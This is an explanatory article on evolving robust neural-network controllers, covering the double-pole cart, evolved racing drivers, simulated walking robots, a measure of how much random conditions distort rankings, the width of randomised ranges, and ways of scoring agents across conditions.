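# Evolving agents that stay robust when conditions vary

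## What a robust evolved agent is

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions by scoring a population of candidates, keeping or recombining the better ones, altering them at random, and repeating. Since the 1990s researchers have used them to produce controllers, the programs or neural networks that turn an agent's sensor readings into actions, for robots, simulated vehicles and game players. An evolved agent is robust if it works well across varied conditions without further evolution or training. Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, in *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, use the word more broadly, for the extent to which any natural or artificial system keeps its function under perturbation. Evolution does not produce robust agents by default. An agent that evolved in only one situation usually fails in others because of how the search scores its candidates.

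### The evolutionary loop

*Evolutionary Robotics* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2015) describes the evolutionary loop for robots. The algorithm starts from random codes, called genotypes. It translates each genotype into a controller, a body part or a whole robot, puts the robot in its environment, lets it act for some time, and computes a fitness score from its behaviour. Candidates with higher fitness become parents. Their offspring are copies with random changes (mutation), sometimes combining pieces of two parents (crossover). The cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out or a candidate reaches a target fitness.

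In most work on robust agents, the genotype encodes the connection weights of a neural network. The designer fixes the wiring and evolution sets the weights. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, adjusts a network using rewards that arrive step by step. Evolution needs only the total reward at the end of the run (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025, in the textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*).

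Many newer algorithms keep no list of parents. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and xNES (exponential natural evolution strategy) keep a probability distribution over weight settings, draw candidates from it, score them, and shift the distribution towards those that did well. OpenAI-ES keeps a single network, scores many slightly perturbed copies of it, and moves its weights in the direction of the sum of the perturbations, each multiplied by its score. In all these variants, fitness is the only information about the agent's behaviour that the search uses. If an ability does not affect fitness, selection cannot favour it and mutation can degrade it.

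### The double-pole problem

Balancing two poles on a cart has served as a test for evolved controllers since Wieland introduced it in 1991. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, extended it so that the floor can slope and the friction between floor and cart can change. The cart weighs 1 kg and moves along a track 4.8 m long. Two poles, one ten times as long and as heavy as the other, stand on it on passive joints, so the only way to keep them up is to push the cart back and forth. Eight quantities vary:

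| Quantity | Range | Does the agent have a sensor for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the floor | 0 to 0.2617 rad (15°) | yes |
| Friction coefficient | 0 to 0.30 | yes |
| Starting position of the cart | −1.5 to 1.5 m | yes |
| Starting speed of the cart | −1.2 to 1.2 m/s | no |
| Starting angle of each pole (two quantities) | −0.1047 to 0.1047 rad (±6°) | yes |
| Starting angular speed of each pole (two quantities) | −0.135 to 0.135 rad/s | no |

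The controller is a network with five sensory neurons, ten internal neurons and one motor neuron, which sets a force between −10 and 10 newtons every hundredth of a second. Because no sensor measures speed, the network has to use successive readings to compute which way things are moving. Each internal neuron therefore receives the previous activity of the others through recurrent connections, which give the network a short memory.

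The genotype is a string of 1,368 bits, eight for each of the 160 connection weights and 11 biases (constant terms that shift a neuron's activity). Each group of eight encodes a number between −5 and 5. Evolution starts with 100 random strings. In each generation, every parent produces one offspring, a copy in which each bit flips with a small probability. A probability of 1%, which changes about 14 bits per copy, worked best. The best 100 of the 200 parents and offspring become the next parents.

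A condition is one setting of everything that can vary, here a list of eight numbers. An episode is one run of one agent in one condition. It lasts at most 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, and ends early if either pole tips more than 36° or the cart leaves the track. The score is the fraction of the 1,000 steps that the agent survived, so an agent that drops a pole after three seconds gets 0.3. If f(a, c) stands for the score of agent a in condition c, then the fitness of an agent over n episodes is

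F(a) = [f(a, c₁) + f(a, c₂) + … + f(a, cₙ)] / n.

An agent's fitness is its average score over the conditions used to decide which agents reproduce, while its performance is its average score over conditions that played no part in selection. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) draw this distinction in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*. Milano and colleagues measured performance on the same 1,000 random conditions for every agent, because there are too many possible conditions to test them all. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents*, Milano and Nolfi (2021) let six quantities take five values each, which gave 15,625 conditions. Eight quantities at five values would give 390,625, and the real ranges are continuous.

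In the running example, robustness then means high performance by a network whose weights no longer change. Because performance is an average, it can hide differences between conditions. An agent with a performance of 0.8 may survive for 800 steps in every condition, or it may balance perfectly in four out of five conditions and fail immediately in the rest.

### Why a single episode selects for the wrong thing

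Pagliuca and Nolfi note that most studies of the standard double-pole task give every candidate one episode from the same start, with the cart at rest in the middle, one pole leaning by 0.07 radians (4°), and everything else at zero. If the simulator has no randomness, the same network then produces the same run each time. The run covers a narrow range of positions, angles and speeds, and fitness depends only on the forces the network applies within that range. The network's response to a cart near the end of the track doesn't affect its chances of reproducing.

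Selection makes this worse over time. A mutation that adds twenty steps to the one run that counts will spread even if it ruins the agent's response to every other start, while one that shortens that run by a few steps will disappear even if it makes the agent competent from a hundred other starts. The agent still gains some ability to handle other starts, because it must recover from every state it passes through in a successful run, and neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. But those states are a small fraction of the possible ones.

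Baxter's 1992 paper *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* gives an early demonstration. Baxter evolved tiny networks that had to learn four simple logical functions during their lifetime. At first the functions and their training examples came in the same order throughout the evolutionary run, and the resulting networks learned correctly only in that order, failing under even slight changes. Baxter fixed this by testing each network in several random orders per generation, and also ran the best network of each generation through all 7,680 possible conditions. In a typical run, the best fitness reached its maximum several generations before the score on this full test did, so fitness alone would have made evolution look finished too early.

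Agents can do much worse in new conditions than in those they evolved in. In *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole*, Nicolau, Schoenauer and Banzhaf (2010) evolved controllers for a single pole and stopped each run when a controller balanced it for 120,000 steps from one random start. All 50 runs succeeded for each of the four versions of their method. They then tested the successful controllers from 625 other starts. The best balanced the pole from 422 of them and the worst from none. A search through all possible pushes showed that at least 168 of these starts are impossible for any controller. On the extended double-pole problem, agents that Milano and colleagues evolved in one fixed episode averaged between 53 and 95 on a test with a maximum score of 1,000, while agents scored in 50 episodes averaged more than 500.

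### Re-adaptation by further evolution

Much of the research on evolution in changing environments measures how quickly a population recovers after the problem changes, which is a different goal from robustness. Milano and colleagues call agents that recover quickly "flexible" and reserve "robust" for agents that cope with new conditions immediately. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, similarly distinguish algorithms that keep running to follow a moving optimum from those that have finished searching and whose solution must keep working when conditions change.

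The goals call for different methods. Someone who wants fast re-adaptation has good reason to keep the population diverse, since some member may already suit the next environment, and needs to measure recovery speed. Neither is necessarily useful to someone who will deploy a single agent from the population.

A method can re-adapt well to a change without being robust to it. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary and reinforcement-learning methods through sequences of twenty tasks. They measured how well each method did on a task after training on it, and how well it did on the next task before training on it, which they call zero-shot transfer. In one kind of sequence, each new task reversed the agent's controls. On two classic control problems, a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and mutates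 its best individuals) re-adapted best and was the only method that fully learned both versions of the controls. But at each reversal its score fell to that of an untrained network, so it had no robustness to this change.

### Plasticity

Plasticity means that an agent alters its own behaviour or connection weights in response to experience within a single episode. Nisioti and colleagues use the word for the ability to learn new tasks over further training, which is closer to re-adaptation. Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* distinguishes evolution, which works on a population over generations, from learning, which works on one individual during its life.

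In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) evolved a controller under bright background lighting for a small simulated robot that had to turn right at a maze junction if a light was on and left if it was off. When they dimmed the background to a tenth of that brightness, the controller with fixed weights missed its goals. They then added a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and the robot reached its goals in dim light. After the run, the controller returned to its evolved weights. By the definitions used here, the evolved controller was not robust to dimming, and plasticity made up for that.

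A robust agent can still behave differently in different conditions. In the double-pole example, the network receives the slope and friction as inputs, so it can push harder on a steep floor without changing its weights. This is ordinary robustness because one fixed rule covers all the cases. The boundary is less clear for networks with memory, which could in principle infer an unmeasured property of the cart from how it responds to the first few pushes, then change their behavior.

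When a network with plasticity copes well with a change in conditions, plasticity may have helped it adapt to the change or may have already improved it beforehand. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) tested this with 2,362 small networks that had some ability to balance a pole. At step 200 of the episode, the experiment abruptly doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier. Networks with plasticity did better after the change. When plasticity was switched off until the change, 66 to 69% of the benefit remained, which Medvid and colleagues interpret as pure adaptation within the episode. This interpretation is convincing for doubled gravity but less so for the heavier pole, where plasticity helped hardly more than it did when the physics stayed the same. Much of that gain may be tuning that would have been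 useful anyway.

### Tolerance of measurement error

The robustness of an evolved agent is different from the search algorithm's tolerance of measurement error. Evolutionary algorithms often have to work with unreliable scores. A camera may misjudge how far a robot has travelled, or a simulation may contain randomness, so the same candidate scores 0.61 one time and 0.57 the next. An algorithm tolerates measurement error if it still picks good candidates from such scores.

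The two are easy to confuse because the standard treatment looks the same in both cases: run several episodes and take the average. Jin and Branke write the noisy case as a true score plus a random error,

measured score = f(a) + z,

where z usually has a mean of zero. There is one true value, f(a), and averaging n measurements shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so four times as many episodes halve it. When conditions vary, there is no single f(a) to recover. There is a function f(a, c) with a different true value in each condition, and each of those values may be perfectly exact.

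Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on a flat floor and 0.2 on a steep one, while agent B scores 0.7 on both. If flat and steep floors are equally common, B is the better agent, with an average of 0.7 against 0.6. Testing only on the flat floor would rank A higher no matter how many episodes were run, because A does score higher there. Correcting the ranking requires episodes on steep floors.

The effect of a condition also depends on the agent. In the example, the steep floor lowers A's score by 0.8 but does not affect B's. Measurement error, as researchers usually model it, affects every candidate equally, is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and averages out to zero. Pagliuca and Nolfi, drawing on earlier work by Branke, contrast this with variation in conditions, whose effects have a non-zero mean and a skewed distribution and depend strongly on the candidate. They argue that techniques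 for saving episodes under noisy scoring, such as statistical tests that decide how many repeats are enough to tell two candidates apart, therefore do not carry over directly. However, an experimenter using a simulator can choose the conditions and give every candidate the same ones, which is not possible with measurement error.

Averaging over a sample of conditions still leaves some error, since the sample may be unrepresentative. Pagliuca and Nolfi illustrate this with two imaginary agents in a world where only the temperature varies, between 0 and 30 °C. The agents' true average scores over that range are 0.55 and 0.46. An estimate from five random temperatures was off by 0.036, and one from ten was off by 0.021. The true averages differ by 0.09, so even a few episodes would usually rank the agents correctly, but agents closer in quality would need more.

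All these averages are taken over a range of variation, the limits within which the experimenter draws the conditions. In the double-pole example, the floor never slopes by more than 15°, either during evolution or in the test of 1,000 conditions. This raises two questions about any method. The first is how to obtain an agent that works well throughout the range when evolution can test it in only a few of those conditions. The second is whether the agent still works outside the range, for example on a 20° slope or on a physical cart whose joints and motor differ from the simulated ones.

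## Choosing which conditions to vary, and how widely

Before evolution starts, the experimenter decides which quantities will vary between episodes and sets limits for each. Selection favours an ability only if some episode tests it, so these decisions largely determine what the finished agent will be robust to. Widening the limits can also stall evolution, because each score depends more on which conditions a candidate happened to draw, and past some point the scores no longer separate good candidates from bad ones.

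### What can vary

Many experiments vary the starting state, such as the position of a cart, the joint angles of a walking robot, or a robot's position in an arena. Agents evolved this way cope with new starting states and gain some resistance to disturbances during the episode, since a push that leaves a cart tilted and moving puts it in a state it could have started from. The benefit does not extend far beyond the range of starting states used during evolution. Salimans and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI-ES in 2017, evolved controllers that tolerated small changes in starting posture, but Pagliuca and Nolfi cite a later criticism that the method produces tolerance to only a rather limited amount of variation.

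An experimenter can also add random noise to the motor commands or sensor readings at every step. Noise on motor commands stands in for things the simulation leaves out, such as dust, wind and small irregularities in the ground (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2022, *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*). Noise on sensor readings prepares an agent for unreliable sensors. To test this kind of robustness, *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) adds errors of 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range to the inputs of finished controllers. One that navigates by laser ranging kept its movement pattern at all three levels. But noise that changes at every step tends to average out, so it is poor preparation for a sensor that always reads 5% too high. Preparing for such a sensor would require an error that stays constant within an episode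 and differs between episodes.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass and its distribution, friction, motor strength and delay, late sensor readings and outside disturbances as common physical conditions to vary. Terrain can be varied too. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes controllers for a simulated rat that trained only on flat ground and were then tested on smooth bumps up to 4 cm high. With one way of driving the joints, a standard neural network trained by an evolution strategy collapsed once the bumps exceeded about 1 cm, but the same kind of network trained by PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, did not. Training on flat ground therefore does not always produce a fragile agent, but the test on bumps was needed to show which network was fragile.

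The body can vary. According to Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart*, the roboticist Josh Bongard forced simulated controllers to work across widely different body shapes, and found that the robots learned faster and were more resistant to knocks. The resistance to knocks suggests that practice with one kind of variation sometimes helps with another. In games and contests, the opponent is also a condition. An agent that always meets the same opponent can win by exploiting that opponent's habits, and only a varied set of opponents selects against this.

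### The racing drivers

Pagliuca and Nolfi's racing experiment shows how closely robustness can depend on which conditions varied during evolution. They evolved neural networks to drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Each network had 12 inputs, covering the car's distance from the track edges, its angle to the road, its speed, and the direction and sharpness of the current and next bends. Two outputs controlled steering and acceleration or braking, and a simple hand-written routine changed gear. The score was the distance covered in about 200 simulated seconds, reduced for leaving the track and cut by a quarter if the car spun.

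Pagliuca and Nolfi kept the car and the circuit, CG-Track1, the same and varied only the starting point, which was random in each episode. A car that starts just before a bend enters it more slowly than one that starts a long way back, so a good driver had to handle every bend at a range of speeds. Each candidate drove three episodes, and Pagliuca and Nolfi measured performance over 25 more. They ran 20 replications for each of five evolutionary algorithms.

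The best network evolved with CMA-ES scored 5,078 and the best from xNES scored 5,047, compared with 4,659 for Inferno, the best human-written driver for that circuit in the simulator's collection. The best networks from two simpler evolution strategies also beat Inferno. The best from NEAT, which evolves the network's wiring along with its weights, fell just short at 4,581. The CMA-ES network's 9% advantage is more impressive because Inferno has a full description of the circuit and computes an ideal racing line before it sets off, whereas the networks react only to inputs about the road nearby.

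This is good evidence that the drivers are robust to different starting points and the different speeds that result, but not that they could race on other circuits. Some skill might carry over because their inputs describe bends in general terms, but they evolved on only one circuit, with one car. Inferno's method, by contrast, should work on any circuit whose description it receives. To select for general driving ability, the experimenter would have to vary the track as well.

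### Measuring the impact of variation

Adding more variation would be an easy decision if it had no cost. When a candidate gets a single episode in a random condition, its score reflects both its ability and the difficulty of the condition it drew. Carvalho and Nolfi devised a way to measure how much the draw matters. The experimenter scores the whole population twice, with new random conditions each time, and ranks the candidates by each set of scores. If the variation has no effect, the two rankings are identical, and if luck determines everything, they are unrelated. The impact of variation, or IV, is the average change in rank, divided by the largest change possible:

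IV = (1/s) × Σ |r₁ᵢ − r₂ᵢ| / (s − 1),

where s is the population size and r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the ranks of candidate i in the two scorings.

Suppose five agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the first time and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 the second time. Their ranks change by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Dividing each change by 4, the largest possible, gives 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1. Dividing this sum by the number of agents, 5, gives an IV of 0.2.

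To interpret this number one needs to know what luck alone would produce. If scores carried no information, an agent's two ranks would be independent random numbers from 1 to s. Of the s² possible pairs, 2(s − d) differ by d, and averaging over all of them gives an expected difference of (s² − 1)/(3s). Dividing by s − 1 gives

IV expected from chance = (s + 1)/(3s).

The rank changes between two random rankings add up to (s − 1)(s + 1)/3 on average, which gives the same value. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021) credit this result to Diaconis and Graham in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*.

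Carvalho and Nolfi define the signal, the share of the ranking that reflects ability, as (0.333 − IV)/0.333, where 0.333 is the chance value of IV. This value holds only for large populations. The error is small for 500 candidates, where the exact value is 0.334, and for 40, where it is 0.342, but for five agents the exact value is 0.4. Their formula gives the example above a signal of 40%, while the exact chance value gives 50%. For five agents ranked at random, their formula would give an average signal of −20%.

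A single measurement is also imprecise. Of the 120 possible second rankings of five agents, 17 give an IV of 0.2 or less, so a random ranking would give a value as low as the example's about one time in seven. In a population of 40, the variance that Ekhad and Zeilberger report implies that the IVs of random rankings typically differ from their mean by about 0.035, a tenth of the range from no effect to pure luck. Carvalho and Nolfi avoid this problem by measuring IV in every generation and averaging.

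The sum of rank changes, an old statistic called Spearman's footrule, has another limitation. Sen, Salama and Quade (2011) point out in *Spearman's footrule* that it treats a swap between the top two items the same as a swap between the bottom two. In the example, both swaps add equally to the 0.2. But the swap at the bottom would make little difference to an algorithm such as CMA-ES, which moves the centre of its distribution towards the best candidates only. Sen and colleagues describe weighted versions, including one that divides each change by the sum of the item's two ranks, so that the swap at the top counts three times as much as the one at the bottom.

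Comparing rankings predates this measure. Hansen and colleagues built a similar check into CMA-ES in *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization*. As *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) explains, their version rescores only a few randomly chosen candidates and looks at how the ranks shift, which takes far fewer extra evaluations than scoring every candidate twice. Their check is meant to let the algorithm respond to unreliable scores as it runs, while Carvalho and Nolfi's measure is meant to help the experimenter choose ranges.

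Giving every candidate the same conditions, as Pagliuca and Nolfi do, removes some of the luck, because no candidate gets an easier episode than another. IV does not fall to zero, though, since different conditions suit different candidates.

### Five walking robots

Carvalho and Nolfi applied the measure to five standard simulated tasks in which a robot must jump or walk towards a destination as fast as possible. The robots are a one-legged hopper with three motorised joints, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah with six each, an ant with eight and a humanoid with 17. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. They evolved the controllers with OpenAI-ES, using 500 candidates per generation for the humanoid and 40 for the others, and ran each experiment 10 times.

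At the start of each episode, every joint angle differed from its central position by a random amount. The spread of these differences is 0.1 radians, or about 6°, in the standard version of the tasks. With that spread and one episode per candidate, the signal was about 25% for the hopper and only 3% for the humanoid. Evolution still produced effective walking in every task except the humanoid's. An algorithm can apparently work with rankings that are mostly luck, provided that the random errors differ from one generation to the next. Pagliuca and Nolfi plausibly suggest that this is because algorithms of this family estimate the direction of improvement gradually over many generations, so they average over many conditions even when each generation is tested in only a few.

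For the humanoid, 3% was too little, and it never learned to walk. When Carvalho and Nolfi cut the spread to 0.03 radians, less than 2°, it learned to walk in most replications. They attribute the earlier failure to the weak signal. Their explanation has some support, because the humanoid also improved at the wider spread when they averaged its score over several episodes. But a narrower spread also makes the task easier, which could explain part of the improvement. With the narrower spread, the humanoid also practises recovering only from small errors of posture.

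IV depends on the range, the task and how the current population behaves, because a robot that corrects its posture quickly cancels much of the variation. The same spread therefore had a very different impact on different bodies, and it could have a different impact on the same body later in evolution, so no single spread will be right for every robot.

### Noise on actions

In a second set of experiments, on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant, Carvalho and Nolfi kept the starting spread at 0.03 and varied the noise on the motor commands. They tried constant noise of 0.01 (the level Salimans and colleagues had used), 0.3 and 0.6, as well as schedules that increased the noise gradually. The schedules did no better than constant noise. They then tested the evolved robots with a starting spread of 0.1 and ten levels of action noise from 0.01 to 0.55. As expected, robots evolved with large action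 noise were robust to it. Constant noise of 0.3 gave the best results overall, although the IV was high.

Evolution tolerated noise on actions much better than variation in the starting posture. Carvalho and Nolfi explain that the effects of action noise build up slowly, so the robot has time to correct them, while a bad starting posture acts all at once at the start. There may also be a statistical reason, since an episode contains up to 1,000 random disturbances of each joint's command but only one random starting posture, so overall luck differs less between candidates. Carvalho and Nolfi left the two hardest tasks, the walker and the humanoid, out of this comparison, although the signal was already weakest there.

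Evolving robots with large action noise sometimes also helped them in tests with hardly any noise. This happened with the tasks' original reward functions, which suit reinforcement learning and include a bonus for every step that the robot stays upright. A robot that stands still in a stable posture therefore collects about 1,000 points. In most replications with little noise, evolution got stuck on this behaviour, because a small mutation that makes such a robot start to move is likely to make it fall, and selection then removes the mutant. With action noise of 0.3, fewer populations got stuck, and the resulting robots did better than those evolved with noise of 0.01, even when tested with noise of 0.01.

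Carvalho and Nolfi's general explanation is that random variation in scores sometimes lets weaker candidates reproduce, which helps the search leave a dead end. Another explanation is that noisy motors make standing still harder, so it scores lower. Both could be true, and these experiments cannot separate them. Adding the same amount of randomness to the scores, without disturbing the motors, would do so. Either way, noise has this benefit only when there is a dead end to escape. When Carvalho and Nolfi used reward functions designed for evolution, which mostly reward progress, the level of noise made no significant difference to the ant in the ordinary test.

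### The cost of a range that is too wide

Several experiments from 2026 compared ranges directly, but they used reinforcement learning, where this kind of variation is called domain randomisation, so the exact widths may not carry over to evolution. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor had to balance a pole. One controller trained with fixed physics, and another trained with mass, inertia and motor response each varying by up to 10%. The second scored lower during training (398 against 428) but higher over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440). A wider range makes high scores harder to reach during training or evolution, so those scores are a poor basis for choosing between ranges.

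Ranges can be too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow set, 0.201 m/s with the intermediate set and 0.265 m/s with the wide set. The paper attributes losses from excessive width to conservative behaviour. An agent that must cope with both slippery and sticky floors may take short, careful steps that suit both, even on an ordinary floor.

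Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with fixed physics and with four widths of variation. They multiplied each quantity by a random factor, which changed its normal value by a percentage within these limits:

| Quantity | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
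|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% | 15% to 30% above or below normal |
| Joint damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% | 30% to 50% below normal or 50% to 100% above |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% | 15% to 30% above or below normal |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% | 30% to 50% above or below normal |
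| Length of body parts | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% | 5% to 15% above or below normal |

One test, near normal physics, used factors from the narrow ranges. The shifted test used only factors outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad and extensive ones. Agents trained on the broad or extensive ranges still did not consistently beat the others on the shifted test. In one task, which involves spinning an object with a finger, agents trained on the narrow ranges did well on the shifted test. In the test near normal physics, training with narrow variation often beat training with none, and widening the ranges further sometimes lost part of the gain.

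Hamed and colleagues suggest that broad variation makes the problem harder and spreads experience too thinly. The arithmetic supports the second point. If the five factors vary independently, all five fall inside the narrow ranges in only about 3% of draws from the broad ranges and about one in 600 from the extensive ranges. An agent trained on the extensive ranges therefore spends almost no time with physics close to normal in every respect. The effect is stronger when more quantities vary. Doubling the width of one range leaves half of the conditions within the old limits, while doubling eight ranges, the number in Milano and colleagues' version of the double-pole problem, leaves one in 256. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a range containing the true value helps little if conditions near that value almost never occur.

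### Setting the ranges

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important physics and the motors' behaviour as accurately as is practical, then varying what remains uncertain. For a physical version of the double-pole cart, this would mean weighing the cart and poles and fixing those values. The floor's slope and friction might differ between rooms, so they should vary across the range the cart is likely to meet. Related quantities should vary together, because impossible combinations, such as a heavier robot with less inertia, waste episodes and can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

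The next step is to do a few short trial runs, recording fitness and IV in each generation. A high IV alone is no reason to change anything, since Carvalho and Nolfi's best robots evolved with a high IV. If fitness also fails to rise and IV stays close to (s + 1)/(3s), the variation is probably hiding the differences between candidates. In that case, Carvalho and Nolfi advise reducing the range or scoring each candidate over more episodes. Their results suggest reducing the variation in starting posture first, since evolution tolerates it least, and leaving the noise on actions until later. If fitness rises easily, the experimenter can try wider limits. *Physical AI* describes an automatic version that widens each range whenever the agent meets a target within it.

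Finished agents then need testing in normal conditions, across the whole range and somewhat beyond it. If performance drops steeply just past a limit, as with the rat's collapse on bumps of little more than 1 cm, the range was too narrow if such conditions could occur in use. A range that is too wide is harder to spot, because an overcautious agent may look steady. Comparing the agent with a second one evolved under tighter limits reveals the problem. If the first is slower or less accurate in normal conditions and no better in difficult ones, the extra width brought no benefit.

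## Scoring agents over several conditions and picking the best one

Once the ranges are fixed, the usual goal is the highest average score over all the conditions inside them. If C stands for a condition drawn at random from the ranges, the true average of agent a is

μ(a) = E[f(a, C)],

where E means the average over every possible draw. Nobody can compute μ(a) exactly for the double-pole cart, so evolution works with an estimate, the fitness F(a) averaged over N episodes. The estimate is right on average. Its typical error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's score from one condition to another. For an agent with σ = 0.3, the error is about 0.3 after one episode, 0.07 after 20 and 0.04 after 50.

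The error usually shrinks faster if the conditions cover the ranges evenly. Latin hypercube sampling, which Pagliuca and Nolfi mention as an alternative to plain random draws, does this for N episodes by dividing each range into N equal slices and drawing one value from each. Twenty episodes would then include one floor slope between 0 and 0.75°, one between 0.75° and 1.5°, and so on up to 15°, each paired at random with values of the other quantities.

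### Average, worst case and spread

The average is only one way to turn several scores into one. These invented scores show how much the choice can matter:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Level floor | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gentle slope | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| High friction | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Cart near the end of the track | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Steep slope | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| **Worst case** | 0.10 | 0.60 |
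| **Standard deviation** | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **Average minus one standard deviation** | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Agent A has the better average and B the better worst case. A third rule penalizes uneven scores by subtracting k times the standard deviation. It picks B if k is above about 0.4 and A if k is below that. Multi-objective selection doesn't require a choice of k. It treats a high average and a low spread as separate goals, and discards an agent only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. Here it would keep both A and B, and the experimenter would choose between them after the run. Pagliuca and Nolfi mention selection for the average, for the worst case, for a low spread and for several goals at once, but use only the average in their own experiments.

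A low spread is useless as the only goal, since an agent that drops both poles immediately in every condition has a spread of zero. Even when used as a penalty, the spread counts an unusually good score against an agent as heavily as an unusually bad one.

Worst-case selection suits uses in which a single failure would be serious, but it works only if every condition is survivable. Many of the test starts in Nicolau and colleagues' single-pole study were impossible for any controller. Every agent's worst case over such a set would be a quick failure, and selection would favor only agents that took longer to fail. The worst case is also hard to estimate. If an agent fails in 5% of conditions, 20 random episodes have a 36% chance of including no failures. Extra episodes can only lower a minimum, so agents scored over different numbers of episodes are not comparable.

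### Taking the minimum and stopping early

Scoring by the minimum does make it possible to reject bad candidates after little testing. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, produced characters for 14 games in the form of short, readable programs. They searched small programs exhaustively rather than evolving them, and in some experiments a coding agent proposed the overall structure, but the scoring problem is the same. A program's score is its minimum over 5 to 50 randomly generated levels. They give two reasons for using the minimum: one lucky level cannot raise it, and a program can be dropped as soon as it scores below the best minimum so far. They also ran the hardest levels first. On average, a program needed only 1.07 episodes, and the exhaustive search tested about two million programs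 per game in 20 minutes.

Scoring by the average allows much less early stopping than scoring by the minimum. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the best agent so far averages 0.8 over 20 episodes, and a new candidate scores 0.5 every time. With the minimum, one episode is enough to reject the candidate if the best agent's minimum is above 0.5. With the average, the candidate can be rejected only after nine episodes, because until then it could still tie by scoring 1.0 in all the remaining ones. The saving would also be smaller in evolution than in Gumin and colleagues' search, where a candidate had to beat the best program. A population keeps many agents, so a candidate only has to beat the weakest survivor, and CMA-ES needs a ranking of all the candidates it will learn from.

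Gumin and colleagues designed their generators so that no level is unwinnable, as worst-case scoring requires. They also trained neural networks on the games with PPO and reported the networks' minimum and average scores. In a game where a mouse avoids cats, the network's minimum was 595 and its average 3,031. The best program from exhaustive search had a higher minimum, 1,088. Gumin and colleagues give no averages for the programs, so it is unknown which does better on average. The comparison of minimums favours the programs, because the search selected them for their minimum, while PPO trains a network to maximise average reward.

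### The same conditions for every candidate

Pagliuca and Nolfi generate one table of random values for a whole generation, with an entry for each episode and each varying quantity, and put every candidate through it. Selection depends on the differences between scores, and the variance of a difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If X and Y come from separately drawn conditions, their covariance is zero. If they come from the same conditions, it is usually positive, because a steep floor tends to lower both scores. This makes the estimated difference more accurate. Suppose a parent and its mutated offspring both have σ = 0.3 and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across conditions, which is plausible when few weights differ. With 20 episodes per agent, the typical error of the difference is 0.095 with separate conditions and 0.030 with shared ones. With separate conditions,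 each agent would need 200 episodes to reach the same accuracy.

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) used it to adapt simulated robot teams to missing or degraded sensors. The method makes random changes to how a robot transforms its sensor readings, compares candidates in short runs with the same random numbers, and accepts a change only if it wins by a set margin. Alqithami removed parts of the method one at a time and found that the shared random numbers were important for its gains in completing mapping tasks.

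The covariance can also be negative, for example between an agent that does well only on flat floors and one that does well only on steep ones. Sharing conditions then makes the comparison less accurate. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) notes that the only way to find out whether common random numbers raised or lowered the variance is to repeat the runs without them. When the agents in a population are closely related, it is safe to assume that the covariance is positive.

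### Rescoring surviving parents

When all agents in a generation share the same conditions, the whole population can adapt to that small sample. Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore generate a new table of conditions from time to time. Changing the table causes a problem in algorithms that keep good parents, such as the one Milano and colleagues used for the double-pole cart. A parent that scored 0.75 on an easy table may average 0.6 over many tables. If it keeps its old score, it will beat better offspring that score 0.65 on a harder table, possibly for many generations. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that surviving parents need a new score. With 100 parents and 100 offspring, this doubles the number of episodes per generation whenever the table changes. CMA-ES, xNES and OpenAI-ES don't need the extra episodes because they draw new candidates every generation.

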